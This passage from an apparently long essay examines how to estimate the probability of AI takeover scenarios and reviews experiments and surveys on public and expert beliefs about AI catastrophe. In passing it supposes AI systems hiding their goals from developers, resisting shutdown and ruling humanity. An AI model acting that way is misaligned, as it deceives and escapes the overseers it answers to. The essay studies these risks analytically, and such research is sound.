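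The 15% covers only loss of control over a superintelligence. Chin and colleagues point out that people can also lose control with much weaker systems. If that happened in 100 of the 1,000 futures without superintelligence, people would lose control in 400 of the 2,000 futures, or 20%.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because with enough steps, a little double counting can make almost any future look very unlikely. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible might say that an AI has only a 5% chance of ever ruling the world. That 5% doesn't belong in the third row, because the first row already accounts for the doubt about superintelligence. The third row should give the chance that the AI gains lasting power if superintelligence exists and people have already lost control of it, which the same person might put much higher.

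Estimating the probability of each claim separately probably reduces conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. With these two questions alone, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second. This fell to 31% when students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men instead of what percentage, and to 11% with both changes.

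### Good stories and fictional evidence

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, supposes that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. If they do, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. Bostrom's example is humanity going extinct without warning and with nothing to replace it. This may be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes fight off, but few people have seen a film about it because the film would be dull. People who notice this "good-story bias" may want to put less weight on dramatic futures and more on what Bostrom calls "boring hypotheses".

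Bostrom expects the correction to move probability towards the risks that are hardest to turn into a plot, and possibly to raise the total risk. For the birth-permit story, that could mean moving some probability towards gradual disempowerment, in which little happens on any given day. But a future in which engineers find and fix the faults in their systems would also be hard to turn into a plot. The bias gives just as much reason to move probability there, and Bostrom's argument gives no way to determine how much should go to each. The argument also starts from a supposition. Bostrom describes the evidence on how people estimate risks as ambiguous, and he warns against assuming that findings about personal risks apply to the end of the world.

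In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) goes further and objects to starting from fiction at all. He complains that more than half the people to whom he mentions advanced AI reply with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Although they don't think the films are true, they ask whether smart machines "led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*" as if it had happened on another planet and they could learn from it. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same when he indignantly defended the abilities of a character in a novel by pointing out that the character had lost most of his hardware.

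A forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one, even when unsure what will happen. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody of a science fiction story that is honest about its uncertainty, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion from a film. *The Matrix* depicts one extremely specific future among an enormous number, and a person who asks whether it will come true has skipped most of the work, which is finding reasons to consider that future rather than another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a proposition that takes 100 bits of evidence to establish, where each bit roughly halves the possibilities that remain. The first 98 bits only make it worth considering, and a few more would make it nearly certain. Debates that begin with a film also tend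 to focus on who would win the war and ignore how many different kinds of mind an AI could have.

This criticism applies to both sides. A film in which a machine takes over, however silly, isn't evidence for or against a real takeover. The criticism also applies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. The escape of Sable, the book's fictional AI, is no more evidence of what a real AI would do than Skynet's attack is, although Yudkowsky and his co-author can fairly reply that they offer it only as an illustration.

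Fiction can still contain a good argument. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin argues that a machine which protects humanity has a reason to protect itself. Her argument would be just as strong in a philosophy journal, and the Machines' behaviour in the story doesn't make it stronger.

### Scenarios as answers to "but how?"

People who doubt that AI could take over often ask how a computer program would do it. An abstract answer about instrumental convergence tends not to satisfy them, which is one reason researchers write scenarios such as the five in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy. A defender of these scenarios can grant that each one is improbable and still argue that it shows how a takeover could happen, and that many improbable routes can add up to a substantial risk.

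Tversky and Kahneman give some support to both parts of this reply. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They also point out that people who judge probability by scenarios tend to overestimate the chance of outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underestimate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. Keeping control of AI looks more like the first kind of outcome, since developers, inspectors and governments would all have to do their parts, and losing control looks more like the second. A person who thinks of one scenario at a time and rejects each as improbable could therefore underestimate the danger.

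With twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The first part of the reply succeeds against a claim that something is impossible. If someone says that an AI without a body could never affect the physical world, a writer can refute this by describing an AI that pays people to carry out its instructions. The scenario has to be possible, and each step has to be one that the doubter would accept or that the writer can defend. It doesn't have to be likely, and extra details do no harm as long as nobody takes them for predictions.

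Detail doesn't make a story more convincing to a doubter when the writer has assumed the step in dispute. For example, a detailed account of the AI's biological weapons won't help persuade someone who accepts that a hostile superintelligence could win but doesn't believe that training would produce one. Similarly, a story in which nobody notices what the AI is planning can't show that nobody would notice. MIRI avoids the details by comparing humanity to a novice playing a top chess program. But people know that the novice will lose because such programs have beaten novices many times. The comparison persuades only those who already accept that an AI would be as far ahead of humanity in a real conflict.

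Adding up the routes works only if they are separate. Suppose there are twenty scenarios, each with a 2% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 33%. But suppose that all twenty require an AI that has hidden its real goals from its developers, and that the chance of such an AI is 10%. Each scenario still has a 2% chance overall if it has a 20% chance once such an AI exists. At least one of the twenty would then be almost certain to follow from such an AI, but the total chance couldn't exceed 10%, however many scenarios were added. A writer who wants to show that the risk is high should therefore spend most of the effort on showing that an AI is likely to hide its goals.

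The same limit applies to the birth-permit story. A ruling AI might cap the population because its shelter is small, because it prefers to spend energy on digital minds, or because of some odd preference left over from training. Each reason can raise the 0.4 in the last row of the table. But even if the reasons made a cap certain, the probability of the whole story would rise only to 2.25%, because reasons for limiting births don't make it more likely that an AI will rule over living people.

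## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

Some critics think warnings of AI catastrophe do harm even when people estimate the odds carefully. The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine pushes nations to compete for it and benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. It also criticized doomsday talk for letting a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while other people go unheard.

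Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender were blunter in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. In their view, AI companies talk about extinction to divert regulators from these harms to imaginary dangers. They argued partly that language models can't reason, which is hard to maintain now that such models prove famous theorems. But their complaint about attention doesn't depend on that claim, since even a real future danger could draw attention away from present ones. Bender repeated the complaint to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

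In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered Nature with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the risk, taken from commercial aviation, of about one serious accident per 10 million flights. By that standard, a critic who is 99% sure that AI won't end humanity hasn't given a good reason to drop the subject.

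An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is reasonable but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Many scenarios still pass this test. Even the complete birth-permit story, at the made-up probability of 0.9% used earlier, is 90,000 times the aviation limit. So the rule can show that a danger deserves some attention, but not how much, or how to divide attention between that danger and harms already happening.

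Price argues that people should care about both doomsday risks and present harms, partly because the same regulators will have to deal with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued that doomsday risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms. This advice is easiest to follow if worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about the other, and researchers can test whether it does.

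### Concern about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. All participants were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

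Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance given the number of tests.

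If headlines about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should fall. The table shows the change in ratings among people who read those headlines, compared with the control group. The last column is a p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

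| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
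| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the critics predict, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance. The seventh comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and showed no such effect, but it wasn't an exact repeat, because participants rated every statement instead of only one. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right, though a little doubt remains about perceived impact.

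The experiments can't settle all of the critics' complaints. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Nature's editors were worried about competition between countries and about who gets to speak, neither of which depends much on what ordinary readers think after seeing five headlines. Participants also saw the headlines only once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments provide no evidence about the effect of years of coverage.

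In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

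So messages about extinction don't seem to distract people from everyday harms, even when the two compete directly. However, the method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last might still persuade people. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. Trippenbach and colleagues work on mobilising the public, so they were hardly neutral about which approach works, but they also want action on catastrophic risks and had no obvious reason to hope messages about them would fail.

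They explain its failure by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations or rule out the simpler one that people find extinction unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it as less likely than the immediate harms.

Wording may also have mattered. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, a one-sentence story about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. With only three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can change the ranking.

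### Beliefs about catastrophe

Reading about catastrophe for less than an hour can worsen people's view of AI, but it is less clear that such reading makes them expect to lose control of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 815 Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. Of these, 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test.

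The researchers report their results as Bayes factors, which give the number of times more probable the data are if there was a real change than if there was none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a change for the worse in views on whether AI is good or bad for society, and 37 for a fall in confidence in safety testing. On loss of control, the data didn't clearly favour either a change or no change. There was moderate evidence that the articles did not change people's views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm, or on whether AI will replace workers.

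A Bayes factor of 147,000 means the change was almost certainly real, not that it was large. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions on safety testing drew gloomier answers, confidence would seem to drop even if nobody had changed their mind. A mismatch between the questions on loss of control could have hidden a real shift. The result for society is easier to trust because that question was the same both times.

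The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and purchases. Some versions used humanlike language, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". The matching version without such language stated that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the thirteenth.

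Stories about a ruling AI nearly always treat the machine as a character with wishes, and critics sometimes blame such language for public fears. The study suggests that what a text claims matters more than whether it describes software as if it were a person, at least immediately after one reading. But this comparison used calm explanations, and the study did not test whether the catastrophe articles would be less alarming without the humanlike words.

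Spoken arguments can also change people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

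Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven broad ranges and this was a move of only one range. Most of the audience, 54 people, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

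The Harvard audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The question also combined extinction and disempowerment, so someone who left the hall expecting machines to rule over living people would have given the same answer as someone who expected them to kill everybody.

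The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but people who have just listened to an author for an hour can guess which answer the author would like. Some may also have changed their estimates because they had thought about the question for longer. If a similar audience had heard a talk on another subject and its average had risen by 2 points, the effect of Soares's talk would be about 4 points, not 6.

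Older tests have the same weakness. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, showed Americans and Dutch people articles and videos about AI and extinction, including one billed as a last warning from Elon Musk. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, all participants followed the same procedure and answered questions before and after. Awareness rose, but support for military involvement in AI development did not.

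*AI x-risk in the news* describes another round of tests, in which awareness rose among 52% of the people who saw an item from *The Economist*, 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*, and around 30% for Fox News. The items differed in content as well as in how much people trust the outlet, so the ranking doesn't show which mattered. The increases may also partly reflect timing, since people who have just read about AI causing human extinction are likely to have it in mind a few minutes later.

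Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned. This is weaker evidence than asking them how concerned they were before and after, because asking people whether their concern has grown encourages them to say yes.

### Newcomers and experts

The talk at Harvard mostly changed the minds of people who knew little about the subject. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, the average estimate rose by 12 points, and none lowered theirs. The average rose by 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to draw any conclusion about experts. All the groups had started from similar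 estimates, so the newcomers' larger increase wasn't due to a lower starting point.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, with a similar outcome. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of the participants, 87 continued past a short text that the survey software had picked at random from four. The four were Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about misaligned AI; an extract from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's well-known warning about technology; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

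Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They became very slightly more worried, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario got much the same response as the *WIRED* article. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". With only about 22 readers for each text, the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect.

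Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, and those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think that the risks are overstated. Field also wonders whether experts mostly meet these arguments in cartoonish versions like *The Terminator*. The link between knowledge and concern could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. If ignorance were the main cause, one might expect a clear text by Russell to change more minds, although a few minutes' reading may not be enough.

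People who have heard an argument before have already decided what they think of it, so hearing it again gives them little reason to change their estimates. Newcomers may change theirs because they are learning something or just because they are deferring to a confident speaker, and the surveys can't distinguish the two. Either way, the effects of such messages will probably shrink as more people hear them. A later Observatory survey, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, suggests that most Americans are still newcomers.

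### Stories of machine rule

No known experiment has isolated the effect of a film or story about an AI governing humanity. The closest one used a film about a friendly robot. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine.

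Students who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Those with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later, so a film can leave an impression of a technology that lasts at least that long. The Harvard survey and the headline experiments didn't test for lasting effects. But a study of 56 students who watched a robot help an old man provides very little evidence of how the public would react to Colossus.

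To study the effect of hostile robots in fiction, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. They describe the results in Good Authority. Half of the people were asked about the films first, to remind them of what they had seen. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder. Fans may differ from other people in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the films made them oppose such weapons. The result for the whole sample suggests that a passing reference to *The Terminator* has little effect on most people.

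Experiments with other kinds of fiction have had mixed results. A separate article in Good Authority describes three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 students, in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical and even violent action against unjust rulers. But Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed people an episode of *The X-Files* and found that it didn't persuade them of conspiracy theories. Their first study had only 78 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect. According to *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, reviews that pool many such studies find that stories tend to move people's beliefs towards the views they express. A story of machine rule might therefore make people more afraid of AI, but it might also lead them to treat the whole subject as entertainment.

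Experiments with headlines, articles and talks can't settle which of these happens. They show that people who read or hear about an AI catastrophe often become somewhat more worried, at least for a while. But a headline has no plot or characters, and the effect of a talk might come from its argument, its speaker or the rest of the audience. If stories affect people mainly by making a future easy to picture, as the experiments on imagined elections suggest, a test with headlines might miss most of the effect.

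Some evidence about scenarios comes from research on dangers other than AI takeover. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event (*The As-If Machine*, 2026). In one experiment, 894 people each used the program to write about a cyberattack on satellites, read a ready-made scenario about such an attack from a NATO workshop, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

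Writing a personal story made the danger feel 0.38 standard deviations closer than reading the scenario did (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). It also raised support for protecting satellites, by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the scenario and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the scenario's own effect. Compared with unrelated writing, reading the scenario made the attack feel about half a standard deviation closer but raised support for action by only about 0.13.

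In a second experiment, about cuts to science funding, even the personal stories hardly changed what people wanted the government to do, though they again made the problem feel closer. The change was greater among people who knew little about science funding. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change policy with a scenario like *AI 2027*, which gives every reader the same story about other people's decisions. But satellites and research grants are familiar parts of government, and an AI ruler is not, so stories about one could have a quite different effect.

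A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Some participants would read a story in which an AI takes over and limits births, others would read a dry summary of the same events, and a third group would read an unrelated story of the same length. The researchers would then ask participants about each of the scenario's five claims separately, both right after reading and two weeks later. Comparing the story group with the summary group would show the effect of the storytelling, and the separate questions would show whether readers had come to expect birth permits or had just become more nervous about AI in general.

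Researchers comparing the effects of a story about AI catastrophe and a dry summary would struggle to find participants who don't already have such a story in mind. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) warns that when an experiment about future technology leaves out details, participants fill them in, sometimes from science fiction they know. Someone who reads the dry summary may therefore picture Skynet anyway. The two groups would then give similar answers, and the story would seem to have less effect than it does.

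## What the public imagines and expects

People can describe a machine dictatorship in detail without expecting to live under one, or expect to lose control of AI without being able to say how. To separate what people imagine from what they expect, Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 others between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was taking a science or engineering degree or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

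The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

### Why bad futures came more easily

Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction unprompted. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third of the sample used a film as shorthand for a whole future. Asked about a distant bad future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Students who avoided such films still knew the plots from conversations and internet jokes. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it", one remarked. Eight students said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven had mentioned it unprompted. They could still be right, since a film title can be a label for an idea that came from somewhere else.

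The worst future one student imagined comes close to the scenario of machine rule. In it, humans fight a war against robots, the robots set up something like a dictatorship, and the people they oppress live in smaller civilisations. The student guessed that the idea came from a film but couldn't name it. The human population in this future may well be smaller, but the student didn't suggest that the robots kept it small on purpose.

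The students described good futures in much less detail. They mentioned better health care, robots that wash the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands, and by far the most common theme was an easier life. Hardly anyone had a film to draw on, though a few used *Her* or *Star Wars*, and some borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. A smaller group said the good one was, but some of them may have been expressing a hope. One said it was easier to imagine partly because they wanted it to happen.

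Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". The students' bad futures involved uprisings and the collapse of civilisation, while their good ones were roughly the present with better appliances. Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to films rather than to any unwillingness to imagine a better world. They argue that films give bad futures a plot, turning points and familiar characters, and that nothing comparable exists for good ones. One student blamed the shortage of stories about good futures on the demands of drama.

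Films may not be the whole explanation. Students might have found a good society harder to describe than a disaster even without them, because a disaster needs only one event, while a good society needs answers to questions about work, money and power on which people disagree. All the students had grown up surrounded by the same films, so there is nobody to compare them with. The interviewers asked about robots as well as AI, which probably brought robot films to mind.

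The students in the second wave relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Using AI had made the films seem exaggerated to some students and more believable to others.

### A milder version, a long way off

Only two of the 60 students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed it contained some truth that the films had, in one student's words, "terribly amplified". Several attributed the exaggeration to films' need for conflict. These students rejected the idea of a robot war but still had milder worries about control, dependence or human autonomy.

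Discounting a film as exaggerated is sensible, but it assumes that the real danger is a smaller version of the one on screen. A scaled-down *Terminator* would be a minor robot revolt, which resembles neither gradual disempowerment, in which no machine attacks anyone, nor sudden extinction, which would be worse than the film, where the humans win.

The students generally placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years in the future. Vicsek and Pinter think this distance let the students accept that parts of a story might come true without feeling that anyone had to act now. The interview may also have encouraged late dates, because students were asked to describe the next 50 to 100 years and might then have placed anything stranger after that period. The last interviews took place in February 2025, before the publication of *AI 2027* and long before AI systems began to prove famous theorems. Students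 today might well give earlier dates.

Carroll's experiments on elections and football suggested that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. The students in Budapest could picture disasters better than anything else, yet they thought modest improvements in comfort were more achievable. Both findings could be true if imagining a disaster makes it seem more likely but still unlikely. The interviews can't show whether imagining has this effect, because every student had to imagine a disaster.

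### When a danger sounds like a film

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern about AI because it resembles a science fiction plot. Someone who thinks *The Terminator* is silly might find a warning that an AI system could resist shutdown just as silly. A few of the students had reacted to the gloom of such films by becoming more positive about AI. But Vicsek and Pinter inferred the possibility of dismissal from their interviews and didn't test it.

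Other evidence that films shape public opinion of AI is thin. One focus group participant in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* had first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and had taken it for "a fantasy world", but this person was dismissing the technology, not a warning about it. In Young and Carpenter's experiment on autonomous weapons, reminding people of films did not change their average opposition to the weapons, which is slight evidence against a strong effect.

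Experts also use "science fiction" as a reason to set a subject aside. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars who worked on AI or its place in society in the summer of 2020. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. One said that human-level AI was "really more of a question for science fiction", and another called the idea that machines could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense". Six years later, with AI systems doing research-level mathematics, both remarks look badly overconfident. The scholars may have had technical reasons and used the phrase as shorthand, but calling an idea science fiction doesn't give a listener an argument against it.

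The scholars' main complaint was that the familiar stories about AI leave out its ordinary uses in gardening, care for the elderly or wildlife conservation, as well as the people who have no say in how companies build it. They thought these stories present AI either as a threat or as the answer to every problem. One spoke of a "story crisis". Another wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E*, in which a small robot cleans up after humanity. A third said that the books by Tegmark and Bostrom contain wonderful stories about superintelligence, which make that danger easy to discuss but don't make it the greatest risk.

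Chubb and colleagues recorded what these scholars believed about public stories, but didn't count the stories themselves. As a remedy, they want more realistic accounts of AI in everyday life, whereas Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious pictures of a better society. One method Vicsek and Pinter recommend is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works out how to get there. The Budapest interviews support their call for more ambitious pictures, because the students already had plenty of everyday examples, such as robot vacuum cleaners, but no larger picture to put them in.

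### Eight stories in a British survey

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of a British online panel. They weighted the answers to match the population, so the survey can be used to estimate how common a belief is in the whole country, which interviews with 60 students can't. The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI judged eight short statements about what it might do, four hopes and four fears. The statement closest to a takeover was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us."

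The table paraphrases the statements. The researchers measured likelihood on a scale from 1 to 10, counting scores of 8 or more as "likely" and 3 or less as "unlikely". They measured concern on a similar scale.

| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Give armies smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
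| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Become better company than other people | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

The four best-known ideas were also the four that most people thought likely, as one would expect if familiarity makes a future believable. But the idea that computers might become more powerful than humans was better known than the idea of smarter weapons, and fewer people thought it likely. Smarter weapons already existed, so people didn't need a story to believe in them.

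About 30% of respondents thought that computers were likely to become more powerful than people. They may not all have expected a takeover, because a computer could be more powerful than its owners in many respects while they kept control of it. More than half of all respondents gave a score in the middle of the scale. Only 20% to 23% in each age group expected to feel the effects in their own lifetime.

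Films came up much less in this survey than among the students in Budapest. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 answered. A quarter of them mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. The difference probably comes mostly from the task. People can describe a technology in a sentence without telling a story, whereas the students spent at least half an hour talking about the future, including the worst one they could think of.

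### Watching films and fearing AI

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. About 43% said killer robots were among the images of AI that came to mind from entertainment. But when respondents picked from a list of things AI can do, only 19% chose taking over the world, while 51% chose replacing human jobs.

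Nader and colleagues found that people who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. Of those who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, about 24% believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. The researchers report a statistically significant link between perceived realism and this belief, but the gap between these two groups alone could easily be due to chance. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI, which doesn't fit the idea that believing in films makes people afraid.

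Even a strong link between watching films about AI and fearing AI wouldn't show that the films cause the fear. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to watch these films and find them realistic. Something else, such as an anxious temperament, could also cause both.

| | Watch AI films | Viewers who fear AI | Don't watch | Non-viewers who fear AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 anxious people | 400 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
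| 500 calm people | 200 | 20 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |

Whether or not they watch the films, 40% of the anxious people and 10% of the calm people fear AI. Yet viewers are much more likely than non-viewers to fear AI, because more of them are anxious. A researcher who measured anxiety could correct for it, but viewers and non-viewers may also differ in ways that nobody thought to measure.

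The same caution applies to favorable views of AI. The University of Delaware's *Artificial intelligence*, which covers another American survey from 2020, lists science fiction among the factors "impacting" people's views. It also reports that 63% of those who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported the development of AI. Using an assistant may have made them more supportive, but people who already like AI are also more likely to buy one.

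Most people have seen at least one such film. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several well-known AI films. Those few may be unusual in other ways, which makes it hard to compare them with viewers. The comparison could also miss a real effect if the films have influenced both groups. The students in Budapest who hadn't seen *The Terminator*, for example, still knew what happens in it.

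### What the public and experts expect in ten years

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked about loss of control more directly. They surveyed 1,100 Germans, chosen to resemble the population, and 119 academics who work on AI. Participants rated statements beginning "In 10 years, AI" on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so a positive average means a group leaned towards expecting the event.

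| In 10 years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| makes political decisions | +4 | −17 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −6 | −29 |
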